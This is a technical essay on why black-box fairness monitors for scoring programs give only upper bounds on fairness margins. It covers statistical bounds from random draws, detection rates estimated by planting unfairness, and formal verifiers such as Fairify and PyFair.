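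The violation for A20 thus proves that the predictor is not robustly clean, but only gives reason to suspect the same of the car. A valid road test had given some independent reason for suspicion, because A20 emitted 215 mg/km, well above its limit of 168. However, that test is not direct evidence about robust cleanness, since a trip on public roads does not stay within 15 km/h of the standard cycle.

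A fairness monitor avoids this problem if it can run the actual scoring program. If the vendor allowed only a few runs and the university trained a substitute on past scores, the smallest score would again apply to the substitute rather than the vendor's program.

### An upper bound on the margin

Suppose the monitor does run the real program. To know how robustly John is treated fairly, Unica would need the smallest fairness score over all possible synthetic inputs, which can be called his true margin. The monitor only knows the smallest score among the inputs it has tried. Trying more inputs can lower this number but never raise it, so

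true margin ≤ smallest score found.

The smallest score found is therefore an upper bound on the true margin. Biewer and colleagues write in the part of their article about cars that a search that finds no violation gives "an upper bound" on robustness. They make a stronger claim in a later sentence about applicants, which would be correct only if the search had found the true minimum, and the monitor cannot determine whether it did.

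The Nissan shows how far apart the two can be. After the cycle with harder acceleration, the smallest score was 180 − 24 = 156, close to the maximum of 180, which a car would get if its emissions did not change at all. After the next cycle, it was 180 − 404 = −224. Someone who stopped after the first of these cycles would have had a high score for a car that broke the contract by a wide margin.

The same can happen with a scoring program. In the previous section, one hiring program gave John and nearly everyone else a score of 0.7, but gave 0.2 to candidates whose slightly better marks fell in a small box. A search that misses the box reports a smallest margin of 0.001, from comparing John with himself. The nearest corner of the box is at an input distance of 0.05, where the illustrative f allows a difference of 0.201. The scores actually differ by 0.5, so the true smallest margin is 0.201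 − 0.5, or about −0.3.

Without looking inside the program, the monitor can give only a trivial lower bound on John's true margin. His score is 0.7 and all scores lie between 0 and 1, so no candidate's score can differ from his by more than 0.7. Since f always allows a difference of at least 0.001, his true margin cannot be below 0.001 − 0.7 = −0.699. This bound holds for every program that gives him 0.7, however unfair, even before the search begins.

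### High scores and low scores

The score is an upper bound, so it is most informative when it is low. If the monitor finds a pair that uses up almost all of the allowed difference, that pair proves that John is at least close to being treated unfairly, and anyone can check it. A high score means only that the search found no such pair, which doesn't rule one out.

For A21, for example, the smallest score found was 38, which Biewer and colleagues describe as a very high robustness estimate and Biewer's thesis calls a very high upper bound. But the true margin could not have been above 40, because the standard drive compared with itself scores 40, so an upper bound of 38 rules out very little. Any confidence this result gives in the predictor for A21 comes from the failure of up to 300,000 trials to find a lower score, not from 38 being a large number.

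Even the score of the A20 violation is only an upper bound on the lowest possible score. The search on cars stops at the first score below zero, so there may be similar drives for which the predictor gives much more than 182 mg/km. The fairness monitor keeps searching until the timeout, so its bound is usually closer to the true minimum, but it can also miss the worst pair.

This predictor is simple enough that a program could calculate the highest possible emissions exactly instead of searching for them. Each second's prediction depends only on the current speed and the change since the second before, so with speeds in whole kilometres per hour, the program could work through the cycle second by second. Nobody could do this for a scoring program without knowing how that program works.

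Scores of different applicants are also hard to compare. Suppose the monitor's best pair uses 20 percent of the allowed difference for one applicant and 80 percent for another. The second applicant's pair is certainly close to the limit. But the search may have missed an unfair pair for the first applicant, so Unica cannot conclude that the program treats that applicant more fairly. If she spends more time searching on one file, its score can only stay the same or get worse, so a careful check can make an applicant look less fairly treated than a hasty one.

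The reported pair is enough to determine whether the program would break a given stricter contract for that pair. Under P, John and Synthia differ by 0.03 in score. The illustrative f permits this, but any contract that allows less than 0.03 at their input distance would make them an unfair pair. Likewise, the predictor for A21 would break a contract that allowed a difference of only 1 mg/km. A university that is unsure how strict its contract should be could therefore test stricter ones on the pairs it has already found, without running the program again.

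### Why the score cannot exceed f(0)

A second limit applies to what the fairness monitor's smallest score can show. It follows from the algorithm's first step and is not a published finding.

The search starts by comparing the applicant with themselves, which gives a score of f(0) for any deterministic program. The monitor replaces its recorded score only when it finds a smaller one, so the final score is never above f(0).

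In the hiring example, f(0) is 0.001, so if the search finds no violation, the reported score must lie between 0 and 0.001. This leaves hardly any room to express how robustly the program treats someone fairly, since the scores themselves range from 0 to 1.

FairnessMonitor compares an applicant with himself as well as with his neighbours. Under the Lipschitz condition, the allowed difference for that pair is f(0) = L · 0 = 0, so any search that finds no violation reports exactly zero. A program that gives everyone the same output gets zero, and so does one that uses up nearly the whole allowed difference between John and each of his neighbours. In the one-number program from the first section, the two synthetic applicants at 75 and 69 percent had scores of 7 and 3, but FairnessMonitor would have reported 0 instead of 3.

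The ceiling affects the monitor's report only when the monitor has found no violation. A score below zero is always lower than f(0), so the monitor still records every unfair pair it tries unless it has already recorded a worse one.

### Passing over Synthia

Because of this ceiling, the monitor can skip Synthia under P and compare John with himself, which gives no information about how the program treats people.

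The table shows how close a program can come to the limit without changing the report. It lists what the monitor would report for John at different drops in score between him and Synthia, if the search tried only those two inputs. The allowed difference at their input distance is 0.0368.

| Difference in score between John and Synthia | Share of the allowed difference | Fairness score of the pair | Score reported | Normalised score reported |
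|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.0368 | 0.001 | 1 |
| 0.030 | 82% | 0.0068 | 0.001 | 1 |
| 0.035 | 95% | 0.0018 | 0.001 | 1 |
| 0.036 | 98% | 0.0008 | 0.0008 | 0.02 |
| 0.037 | 101% | −0.0002 | −0.0002 | −0.006 |

The report is the same for a program that treats John and Synthia identically and for one that uses 95 percent of the allowed difference. Just before the violation, the normalised score falls from 1 to 0.02.

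Biewer and colleagues say that the normalised score of a fair output lies between 0, which means almost unfair, and 1, which means as fair as possible. With this contract and marks in whole percentages, the monitor cannot return most of the values in that range. Any synthetic candidate who differs from John is at least 0.0045 away from him, and at that distance f allows an output difference of at least 0.0368. Such a candidate replaces the comparison of John with himself only if its fairness score is at most 0.001, which normalises to at most 0.001 / 0.0368, or about 0.027. So if the search finds no violation, the monitor returns either exactly 1 or a value between 0 and 0.027. An overseer could easily take a column of ones as the best possible result, but they only mean that the search found no pair within 0.001 of the limit.

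Under a Lipschitz contract, the normalised score of the first comparison is zero divided by zero, so the designer has to choose a value for it. Biewer and colleagues suggest in a footnote that any value from 0 to 1 could be reasonable, depending on the context. But the case is common here, because every applicant without a known violation gets the chosen value unless another pair scores exactly zero. Choosing 1 makes all these applicants look perfectly fair, while choosing 0 makes them look almost unfair.

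The problem remains when the monitor checks a whole set of applicants at once. Biewer and colleagues say the result then shows how far the least fairly treated applicant is from unfair treatment. The search begins with an arbitrary member of the set and compares that person with everyone in it, including themselves. If no pair scores below f(0), the search can return this arbitrary person as the least fairly treated.

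### Leaving out the first comparison

One repair is to ignore the comparison of John with himself, which helps when marks are whole percentages. The closest possible candidates are then 0.0045 away, and if they all had John's score, the reported score could be as high as 0.0368. If Synthia were among the candidates tried, the monitor would report her score of 0.0068.

If marks can have many decimal places, the same ceiling comes back when the search tries someone almost identical to John. A candidate whose skill mark is 0.2001 instead of 0.2 is about 0.00004 away from him. If the program gives both the same score, their fairness score is about 0.0014, which is again lower than Synthia's. The ceiling therefore comes mainly from the contract, which allows almost no difference between near-identical people, so their fairness score is close to zero even when the program treats them exactly the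 same.

### Why the cars do not have this problem

The search on cars also has a ceiling, but a harmless one. All drives within 15 km/h of the standard one have the same allowed difference, so the standard drive compared with itself gets the highest possible score, which is 40 for A21. The more a drive's emissions differ from those of the standard drive, the lower its score, so the score of 38 means that the largest difference found was 2.

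In the hiring example, the allowed difference grows with the distance, so comparing John with himself gives one of the lowest scores instead of the highest. A pair can have a large difference in score and still not replace that comparison.

A fairness contract could also use a constant limit. Suppose it allows a difference of 0.1 between candidates who are within 0.05 of each other and sets no limit for candidates further apart. John compared with himself then scores 0.1. Under P, Synthia scores 0.1 − 0.03 = 0.07, so the monitor reports her. Under P′, Synclair scores 0.1 − 0.18 = −0.08, which is a violation. These are the verdicts that Biewer and colleagues wanted. The reported score is also easy to explain, because subtracting it from 0.1 gives the largest difference in score found between John and anyone similar to him.

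A constant limit also removes the rise in score that otherwise keeps the search near John. The score stays the same as long as the program's output does, so the search can move freely within the permitted distance.

The drawback is that a constant limit treats everyone inside the threshold alike. Someone who differs from John by one percentage point may differ from him by 0.1 in score, the same as someone at the edge of the range, while someone just outside may have any score. Some people may find this acceptable, since Shah's respondents gave a rule of this kind. A compromise is to let the limit grow but start it higher. With f(d) = 0.03 + 2d, John compared with himself scores 0.03 and Synthia scores about 0.009, so the monitor would again report her.

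### Searching for the largest share

If the contract has to keep its shape, the monitor could minimise the normalised score, as suggested earlier. This is the same as looking for the largest share of the allowed difference that any pair uses up:

share = dOut(P(iₐ), P(iₛ)) / f(dIn(iₐ, iₛ)).

The share is 1 minus the normalised score, so a share above 1 marks an unfair pair. John compared with himself has a share of 0, as long as f(0) is above zero. Any pair whose outputs differ has a larger share, so it replaces this comparison. Under P, the monitor would report Synthia, with a share of 0.82.

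For a Lipschitz contract, the monitor would have to define the share as 0 for identical inputs. For pairs at a positive distance, the share is the difference in output per unit of input distance, divided by L. The search then looks for the steepest change in the program's output moving away from John. John and Synthia have a steepness of about 6.7, so their share is about 0.67 if L is 10. The original score would have been 0 regardless of the steepness.

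The largest share found is still only a lower bound. If it is 0.82, the true largest share is at least 0.82 and may be above 1. But the number now depends on the program, and Unica can look at the pair that produced it.

Shares can exaggerate small differences. For the earlier candidate with a skill mark of 0.2001, f allows a difference of about 0.0014. If the program scores this candidate 0.0012 lower than John, the pair has a share of 0.88, and the monitor would report it instead of Synthia, even though hardly anyone would care about a difference that small. Requiring a minimum distance between John and the synthetic candidates would prevent such reports, but the monitor would then miss violations involving people closer to him than that minimum.

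The report can also use shares without the search being guided by them. The monitor already calculates both distances for every trial, so it can record both the smallest fairness score and the largest share without running the program again. A designer could then leave the search as it is and still show Unica the more informative pair.

### Failed attacks and certificates

Biewer and colleagues regard measures of individual fairness as a kind of robustness measure, with differences between people in place of noise or deliberate attacks. Research on such attacks has the same asymmetry. An attack on an image classifier searches for a small change to a picture that changes the label the classifier gives it. If the attack succeeds, the size of the change is an upper bound on how much the picture can change safely, but a failed attack gives no lower bound, because a smaller or better-chosen change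 may still succeed.

A certificate gives such a lower bound because it proves that no change up to a certain size can alter the label. The fairness monitor corresponds to the attack, and a verifier would have to supply the certificate.

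## Statistical bounds on the unfairness a search has missed

A black-box monitor can put an upper bound on how common John's unfair counterparts are, but it cannot prove that a program treats him fairly. To get this bound, it must draw synthetic candidates at random, without using the results of earlier trials to choose the next one.

### What independent draws add

Suppose the monitor draws N synthetic candidates independently from a distribution fixed in advance. Let v, the unfair fraction, be the probability that a draw forms an unfair pair with John. Each draw misses with probability 1 − v, so all N miss with probability (1 − v)ᴺ. If v is larger than some number ε, this probability is below (1 − ε)ᴺ. So if all N draws miss, the unfair fraction is at most ε with confidence 1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ.

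At 95 percent confidence, ε is roughly 3 divided by N.

| Independent draws without a violation | Upper bound on the unfair fraction | Time at 50 milliseconds per run |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.5% | 10 seconds |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2.5 minutes |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 25 minutes |
| 3 million | one in a million | 42 hours |

The 95 percent confidence applies to the search method. If more than 0.1 percent of the distribution were unfair to John, fewer than 5 percent of searches with 3,000 draws would find nothing. This doesn't mean that this program has a 95 percent probability of being within the bound, because that probability also depends on how likely unfairness was before the search.

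A 5 percent chance of error adds up over many applicants. If the unfair fraction were just above 0.1 percent for all 4,096 applicants in Unica's story, a search with 3,000 draws per applicant would find nothing unfair for about 205 of them. For the bound to hold for everyone at once with 95 percent confidence, the Bonferroni correction described earlier limits each applicant's chance of error to 0.05 / 4,096, or about 0.0012 percent. This takes about 11,300 draws per applicant.

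Drawing separate samples for each applicant would take one machine about 27 days, but reusing the same 11,300 synthetic people for everyone would take less than ten minutes. The joint bound still holds because it adds up the separate chances of error, which is valid even when applicants share draws. But a shared distribution cannot concentrate on people who resemble each applicant.

### A small fraction is not zero

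If marks are whole percentages, there are 10.5 billion possible candidates, and 0.1 percent of them is 10.5 million. In the earlier hiring program with the small box, the unfair fraction under uniform draws is 3.1 × 10⁻⁷, so a bound of 0.1 percent is correct even though every candidate in the box forms an unfair pair with John.

The bound is more useful when the draws are closer to John. If each draw changes all five of his marks by up to 0.1 in either direction, the box makes up 0.098 percent of the distribution. This is still just below the bound from 3,000 draws, but at least one of 30,000 draws would almost certainly land in the box.

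The bound does not depend on how many features the program uses. This is consistent with the earlier finding that each extra mark makes a box of fixed width much harder to hit, because a box that fills a given fraction of the space is wider when there are more marks. A box that fills 0.1 percent of the space has a side of 0.001 with one mark, 0.25 with five and 0.5 with ten. With ten marks, the program could therefore be unfair across half the range of every mark and still be within the bound.

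The choice of distribution determines which unfairness counts. A distribution that imitates real applicants avoids unrealistic ones, but it gives little weight to unusual ones. If one in 5,000 applicants comes from a certain small university, a program could treat that university's graduates unfairly in every comparison with John and still have an unfair fraction of 0.02 percent.

### Why the bound fails for a guided search

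The calculation raises 1 − v to the power N, which is valid only if every trial has the same chance of finding a violation, regardless of earlier results. It therefore doesn't apply to a guided search, which uses earlier results to choose each trial.

The one-number program from the first section shows how wrong the bound can then be. Suppose the program gives 60 points for any test result above 61 percent and 0 for all others. The contract again allows a difference of 5 points per percentage point, and the applicant has 70 percent. Results of 59, 60 and 61 percent form unfair pairs with this applicant, so the unfair fraction is 3 in 101, or about 3 percent. A search that moves one point at a time and accepts only lower fairness scores would never get past 69 and 71. After 3,000 trials it would have found no unfair pairs, and the formula would give an upper bound of 0.1 percent, about a thirtieth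 of the true fraction.

Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues (2021) explain in *PART-X* that guided searches find violations quickly because they sample selectively, which also makes it hard to conclude anything when they find none.

A monitor can divide its runs between independent draws and a guided search. With 200 runs, it could make 100 independent draws and spend the rest on the search, perhaps starting from the lowest-scoring draw. If it finds nothing, the 100 draws support a bound of 3 percent, compared with 1.5 percent for 200 draws. The guided search may find what the draws missed, but it does not improve the bound.

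Guided searches can also be part of a valid estimate if they start from randomly sampled people. For example, *Statistical inference for individual fairness* (2021) runs a guided attack from each sampled person and calculates a confidence interval for the average result in the population. *Auditing ML Models for Individual Bias and Unfairness* (2020) had proposed using a similar interval as a certificate of individual fairness. In both papers the stated confidence is asymptotic, meaning it becomes accurate only as the sample grows. The 2021 test also compares the program's error before and after each attack, so the auditor has to know the right answer for each person, and Unica does not.

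A simpler bound would suit a search that is too slow to run on every applicant's file. If a university picked 299 applicants at random from a large pool and the search found no violation for any of them, it could be 95 percent confident that the same search would find one for at most 1 percent of the pool. The bound doesn't cover unfairness that the search always misses.

### Bounding the score

Independent draws can also limit how low the fairness scores go. Akella, Ahmadi and Ames (2022), in *A Scenario Approach to Risk-Aware Safety-Critical System Verification*, use the smallest score in a random sample as a lower bound for most of the distribution. To be confident at level γ that at least a fraction 1 − ε of the distribution scores no lower than the smallest score found, they need

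N ≥ log(1 − γ) / log(1 − ε)

independent draws. The method makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution of scores.

They tested it on three simulated robots that had to reach their goals without coming within 15 centimetres of each other. For a confidence of 99.9999 percent and an ε of 2.75 percent, the formula requires 496 trials, and they ran 500, each with random starting positions and goals. The smallest score was 0.0103, so every trial met the requirement. In 20,000 further trials, only 0.13 percent scored lower.

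Akella and colleagues then repeated the procedure 50 times. The fraction of trials that scored below a batch's smallest score was never more than 1.14 percent, well within the allowed 2.75. With six robots and the same number of draws, it was never more than 1.46 percent. However, the lowest score in the repetitions with three robots was −2.26. The bound from the first batch was correct, but these robots could still break the requirement, even though they had gone 500 trials without a failure.

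As the previous section explained, the smallest score a fairness monitor finds is only an upper bound on John's true margin. But if that score comes from 3,000 independent draws, then with 95 percent confidence, at most 0.1 percent of the distribution scores lower. The monitor has to leave out the comparison of John with himself, since that is not a random draw. The same reasoning applies to the share of the allowed difference that a pair uses up. If the largest share in 3,000 draws is 0.82, then with the same confidence, at most 0.1 percent of the distribution uses up more.

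The method of Akella and colleagues also allows for random behaviour, so it can cover a scoring program built on a language model, provided each run is independent. ε is then an upper bound on the probability that a random comparison, run once, breaks the contract. Such a program may occasionally break the contract by chance, so an auditor may not get 3,000 comparisons without a violation, but can count the violations instead. If three of 3,000 independent comparisons break the contract, a standard calculation puts the violation rate at no more than about 0.26 percent, again with 95 percent confidence.

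### Modelling the untried inputs

An auditor who assumes more about the program may learn more from the same number of trials. Part-X, the method of Pedrielli and colleagues, assumes that similar inputs usually have similar scores. It divides the input space into boxes and fits a Gaussian process in each box. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that predicts the score at untried inputs and how uncertain each prediction is. Part-X classifies a box as meeting the requirement if even the lowest plausible score in it is above zero, and as violating the requirement if even the highest is below zero. It splits the remaining boxes and tries more inputs in them, and it can reverse an earlier classification. At the end, it estimates what fraction of the input space violates the requirement.

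The theory behind the method assumes that the score is bounded and changes smoothly within regions, though it may jump between them. It also assumes that the settings of the Gaussian process are known, and it requires the first model in each box to pass a check against its own data.

Pedrielli and colleagues tested Part-X on a simulated F-16 fighter with a system meant to keep it from hitting the ground. Each simulation set the aircraft's initial roll, pitch and yaw, and the aircraft had to stay above the ground for 15 seconds. They ran Part-X 50 times from each starting altitude, with up to 5,000 simulations per run, and compared it with 50 runs of uniform random sampling, totaling 250,000 simulations.

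| Starting altitude in feet | Part-X runs that found a crash | Uniform random runs that found a crash | Part-X's upper limit on the crashing fraction, per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,300 | 50 | 50 | 702 |
| 2,338 | 35 | 15 | 12 |
| 2,338.2 | 23 | 6 | 10 |
| 2,338.4 | 4 | 0 | 9.3 |
| 2,338.5 | 0 | 0 | 8.8 |
| 2,350 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |

At 2,338.4 feet, none of the 250,000 random simulations crashed, but Part-X found crashes and estimated the crashing fraction at 3.3 in a million. This is consistent with the simple bound from the random simulations, which is 12 in a million. At 2,338.5 and 2,350 feet, neither method found a crash, but Part-X's intervals for the crashing fraction run from zero to a small positive number. Pedrielli and colleagues call the result at 2,350 feet inconclusive and let the engineer decide whether such a risk is tolerable.

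These limits call for more caution than the simple bound. They reflect how much the estimates varied across the 50 runs, so they would not reveal an error that the model makes in every run.

The ARCH competition described earlier gives a reason to worry about such errors. In the 2026 report by Khandait and colleagues, Part-X is the only method with probabilistic bounds, and its results come from the 2025 edition. One requirement was that a car stay in second gear for 2.5 seconds after shifting into it. With input signals of a fixed shape, uniform random trials found a violation after 74 simulations on average, which suggests that more than 1 percent of inputs violate the requirement. Part-X also found violations in all ten runs, yet both ends of its 95 percent interval for that share were zero.

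On the requirement that the last two of five cars regularly keep a gap of at least 8, Part-X found no violation and again gave an interval from zero to zero. Two other tools each found violations in eight of ten runs. Uniform random trials found none either, but 15,000 of them support only the conclusion that at most 0.02 percent of the inputs violate the requirement, which is consistent with the violations the other tools found.

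Khandait and colleagues do not analyse these intervals in depth. A likely cause is the number of dimensions. Each trial with the five cars takes 40 numbers to describe, compared with three for the F-16, and Part-X had at most 2,000 trials, so most of its estimate must have come from the model. A scoring program with hundreds of features would be harder still. A Gaussian process fitted to John's neighbours would not reveal the small box unless a trial had landed in it.

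### Extrapolating from the worst cases

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that estimates the size of rare extremes, such as the temperature on the hottest day of a summer. It uses the largest values in a sample of independent observations to estimate the largest value in a longer series.

Monjezi, Kreinovich and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Testing through Extreme Value Theory*, apply the theory to programs that predict, for example, whether someone has a high income. They change only a person's race, sex or age group and measure how much the predicted probability of a good outcome changes. They then fit an extreme value distribution to the largest changes, usually the top 50. Before fitting, they test whether these values thin out quickly enough to justify extrapolating. If not, they generate more records with a neural network trained to imitate the data and test again.

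For a neural network trained on census data, changing Black people's race to white raised their predicted probability of a high income by 0.03 on average. But Monjezi and colleagues expect the largest increase to be 0.42 in 1,000 cases and 0.47 in 2,000. The corresponding figures for changing white people's race to Black are 0.14 and 0.16. Across nine datasets and four kinds of model, they could extrapolate in this way for 76 of 80 combinations of model and group, though for 14 of these only over a limited number of cases.

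The method also revealed harm that did not show up in averages. A standard technique for reducing bias cut the census model's average unfairness, measured by differences in error rates, from 0.05 to 0.02. But the largest expected change in 2,000 cases rose from 0.47 to 0.81 for Black people and from 0.16 to 0.95 for white people.

A fairness monitor could apply this approach to near misses. From a set of independent draws, it could take the 50 pairs that use the largest shares of the allowed difference and estimate the largest share that 100,000 draws would produce. If the estimate is above 1, an unfair pair probably exists even though the monitor has not found one, and Unica would have a reason to continue that applicant's search.

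An estimate below 1 is much weaker evidence, because it assumes that the untried cases follow the same pattern as the sample. In the program with the small box, everyone outside the box gets the same score as John, so a sample that misses the box shows no score differences to extrapolate from. Monjezi and colleagues point out that they have no ground truth for the worst cases and that the results may not hold for people unlike those in the training data. They checked that the fitted distributions matched the observed extremes, but could not check them against the true maximum. The method also needs independent observations, so the monitor could not apply it to the trials of a guided search.

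### The search as a test with a detection rate

None of these methods gives the probability that the program is unfair to John after a guided search has found nothing. That probability depends on two more numbers. One is p, the probability before the search that an unfair pair exists for him. The other is the detection rate s, the probability that the search finds a violation if there is one. The search is sound, so it never reports a violation for someone whom the program treats fairly. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an unfair pair exists despite the failed search is

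p(1 − s) / (p(1 − s) + 1 − p).

Suppose the program is unfair to 100 of 1,000 applicants. A search with a detection rate of 0.8 finds violations for 80 of them and misses 20. The other 900 also pass, so 20 of the 920 applicants without a known violation, or about 2 percent, have an unfair pair. With a detection rate of 0.2, the search misses 80, so the share is 80 of 980, or about 8 percent, only slightly below the 10 percent before the search.

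| Probability of unfairness before the search | After a failed search, s = 0.2 | s = 0.8 | s = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 0.2% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 8% | 2% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 44% | 17% | 1% |

Even without a good estimate of p, Unica can work out how much a failed search should change her mind, because it multiplies the odds of unfairness by 1 − s, whatever the odds were before. The odds fall by 20% if s is 0.2 and by 99% if s is 0.99.

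The detection rate also affects what she should infer from the violations the monitor found. In the story, the monitor flags three of 4,096 applicants. If the detection rate is 0.8, she should estimate that it missed about one other applicant with an unfair pair, or about twelve if the rate is 0.2.

For N independent draws, the detection rate is s = 1 − (1 − v)ᴺ, where v is the unfair fraction. With 3,000 draws, s is 0.95 if v is 0.1 percent, but only 0.0009 if the unfairness is confined to the small box. A single value of s is therefore an average over the kinds of unfairness that might exist, weighted by how likely each kind is. There is no such formula for a guided search, so s has to be measured.

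### Planting unfairness to measure the detection rate

One way to measure s is to plant unfairness and count how often the search finds it. Software developers do something similar in mutation testing, where they deliberately put faults into a program and count how many their tests catch.

The university can plant an unfair pair without access to the program's inner workings. It puts a small piece of software between the monitor and the program. The software alters the scores of synthetic applicants in a chosen region near the real applicant and passes on the rest unchanged. The university first checks that the altered scores break the contract. It then runs the monitor with its usual timeout and counts a success only if the reported pair lies in the altered region, since the program may have other unfair pairs. If the monitor finds the planted pair for 80 of 100 applicants, the estimate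 of s is 0.8, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.71 to 0.87. At ten seconds per search, the test takes about 17 minutes.

The estimate may not hold for real unfairness, because a person chose what to plant. Suppose all the planted cases are like the jump in P′, where changing a single mark is enough to reveal the unfairness. As calculated earlier, 200 trials that each replace one of John's marks have about a 70 percent chance of finding an unfair pair of this kind. If p is 10 percent, a search that finds nothing would then appear to reduce the probability of unfairness to about 3 percent. But if the real unfairness lies in a box that requires changes to all five marks, these trials can never find it, and the probability is still 10 percent.

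Success on one task also does not reliably predict success on another, as the competition between falsification tools showed. The estimate becomes too optimistic if the designer adjusts β and the proposal scheme until the search finds the planted cases, so the university should reserve some kinds of planted unfairness for a final test. It could report a separate detection rate for each kind, such as jumps in one mark, combinations of two marks and small boxes, because an average would hide a kind that the search never finds.

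Real violations would make a better test where they are available. The university could run a much longer search, perhaps an hour each, for a random sample of applicants. Among the applicants for whom the long search finds a violation, it could then measure how often the ordinary ten-second search finds one too. These cases reflect how the actual program goes wrong, but they exclude any unfairness that an hour's search would miss. The ten-second search would probably miss most of that too, so its true detection rate is likely to be lower than the measured one.

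## Verifiers that can prove fairness, and their own timeouts

Unlike the monitor, a verifier can prove that no unfair pair exists. It analyzes the program's internal calculations for many inputs at once, instead of running the program on one input at a time.

### Asking a solver for an unfair pair

The usual method compares two copies of the program. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes it for neural networks. The verifier gives each copy its own input, requires the two inputs to be similar, and checks whether the outputs can differ by more than a tolerance. To do this it uses a solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of mathematical conditions. The solver may find such values, which form an unfair pair, or prove that none exist, or run out of time and return "unknown".

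In the networks that most of these tools handle, each neuron computes a weighted sum and outputs it if it is positive, or zero otherwise. The solver may have to consider both cases for every neuron, so n neurons can lead to 2ⁿ combinations, as Biswas and Rajan explain in *Fairify* (2022). Two copies of a 24-neuron network have about 280 trillion combinations, though a solver can rule out many of them at once.

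Many verifiers save work by calculating bounds. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a tiny network that takes two features, a from 0 to 8 and b from −1 to 1. One neuron computes a + 6b and the other a − 6b, and each replaces a negative result with zero. The output is 1 minus a tenth of each neuron's result, so someone with a = 4 and b = 0 gets 0.2. Each neuron's result is at most 14, so the output cannot be below 1 − 1.4 − 1.4 = −1.8. This bound is correct but loose. The two neurons cannot both reach 14 for the same input, and the lowest output is actually −0.6.

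Suppose the contract allows everyone's output to differ from this person's by up to 1.5. The loose bound only shows that the difference is at most 2, so it doesn't prove fairness. The verifier can split the range of b at zero. For b between 0 and 1, the first neuron's result is at most 14 and the second's is at most 8, so the output is at least −1.2. The other half has the same bound by symmetry, and no output is above 1. All outputs are therefore within 1.4 of this person's 0.2, so the network is fair to this person. The proof covers infinitely many synthetic inputs without running the network on any of them.

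The same calculation shows that the person's true margin is at least 1.5 − 1.4 = 0.1. The monitor could not provide a lower bound. If the monitor has tried a = 8 and b = 1, where the output is −0.6, it has found a fairness score of 0.7, so the true margin lies between 0.1 and 0.7. Splitting b into four parts would raise the lower bound to 0.4.

### What a verifier needs

These verifiers require the network's structure and weights, or every branch of a decision tree, along with a precise description of which inputs are valid. Huang, Hong and Yu (2025), in *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models*, warn that without this description a solver may return combinations of features that no real person could have. They add that a proof applies to the verifier's encoding of the program, and that this encoding may round numbers differently from the deployed program. The monitor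 avoids the rounding problem because it runs the deployed program itself.

A vendor may not want to reveal its model's weights. *FairProof* (2024) lets the vendor produce a fairness certificate for each query, with a proof that the customer can check without seeing the model. Checking a proof is quick, but producing one took minutes even for very small networks.

### One person or everyone

Proving fairness for one person's surroundings is much easier than proving it for the whole domain, where both inputs can vary. Func-fairness for John needs only one copy of the program, because his score under P is fixed at 0.53 and the verifier only has to check whether any other candidate's score is too far from that. However, the proof covers only John, and Akash and colleagues point out that tools that check the surroundings of a given input cannot certify individual fairness for all inputs.

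Ma and colleagues' tool, ProF, changes a network's weights until the network is provably fair to 100 chosen people. In tests on nine combinations of dataset and protected attribute, it succeeded for all 100 people every time. The proof covers only those people, however. Across the full datasets, changing the protected attribute could still change the decision for an average of 0.43 percent of people, down from 10.56 percent originally.

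### A narrower condition

Most of these verifiers check that changing a protected attribute, such as race, sex or age, never changes the decision. This is narrower than func-fairness because it does not cover John and Synclair, who differ only in skill, or a large gap between two scores on the same side of a threshold. A program that never receives the protected attribute also passes automatically. The program in Unica's story would therefore pass a check for race even though it treats Alexa worse than Syntbad.

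Some tools also allow small differences in other features. The closest to a fairness contract is SABRE, which Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*. It tries to prove that two outputs differ by at most δ whenever no feature differs by more than ε. This is the constant limit discussed earlier, with input distance measured as the largest difference in any feature.

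SABRE first calculates bounds on the difference between the two copies of the network, then splits the problem where those bounds are too loose. Within time limits of seven minutes to two hours, the bounds alone solved 115 of 817 problems, splitting solved another 204, and 498 remained unsolved. The networks had between 305 and 9,518 neurons. For the image networks, even this "global" check covered only pairs near a given picture.

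### Fairify and its unfinished proofs

Biswas and Rajan tested their tool, Fairify, on 25 networks with 10 to 318 neurons, which predicted people's income, their credit risk or whether they would subscribe to a bank product. When they first gave the two-copy question directly to a solver, it settled one network within 30 hours.

Fairify makes verification easier by splitting the input space into parts, between 201 and 16,000 depending on the dataset. Within a part, many neurons always output zero, so Fairify can remove them without changing the network's results there. The solver then has 100 seconds to check the smaller network. If the solver runs out of time, Fairify also removes neurons that appear inactive based on 1,000 simulated inputs, and runs the solver for another 100 seconds. A proof from this second attempt holds for the reduced network, which may differ from the original.

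With 30 minutes per network, Fairify settled 19 of the 25. Biswas and Rajan call these networks "verified", which is easy to misread, because in all 19 cases Fairify had found an unfair pair. It did not prove any of the 25 fair as a whole, but it did prove many parts fair:

| Network | Neurons | Parts in total | Proved fair | Unfair pair found | Unknown | Not tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
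| GC4 (credit risk) | 24 | 201 | 199 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| BM8 (bank product) | 141 | 510 | 16 | 0 | 7 | 487 |
| AC7 (income) | 145 | 16,000 | 7 | 0 | 7 | 15,986 |
| AC4 (income) | 221 | 16,000 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 15,992 |

The last three networks were all unfair. Fairify found unfair pairs in BM8 and AC4 when given twice the time and smaller parts. Huang and colleagues later found one in AC7 with PyCT, a tool that starts from one person's record and uses a solver to look for a change in the protected attribute that alters the decision. PyCT found unfair pairs in 23 of the 25 networks, including five that Fairify had left undecided after 30 minutes. But it found none in GC4, where only two of the 201 parts contained any.

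### Few networks proved fair

PyFair, which Huang and colleagues presented in September 2025, extends PyCT to two copies of a network. It can therefore search the whole domain for an unfair pair, and it can prove that none exists if it gets through every possible combination of neuron states. They ran it on 17 of Fairify's networks, with two or three protected attributes at once. It found unfair pairs in 15 but did not prove the other two fair, one of which was again GC4.

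To test whether PyFair could complete a proof, Huang and colleagues took five credit-risk networks and zeroed every weight leading from the person's age, so that age could not affect the decision. PyFair proved two of the five fair and left the other three undecided after 30 minutes.

| Original network | Neurons | Result for the version that ignores age | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GC3 | 23 | fair | 1,798 seconds |
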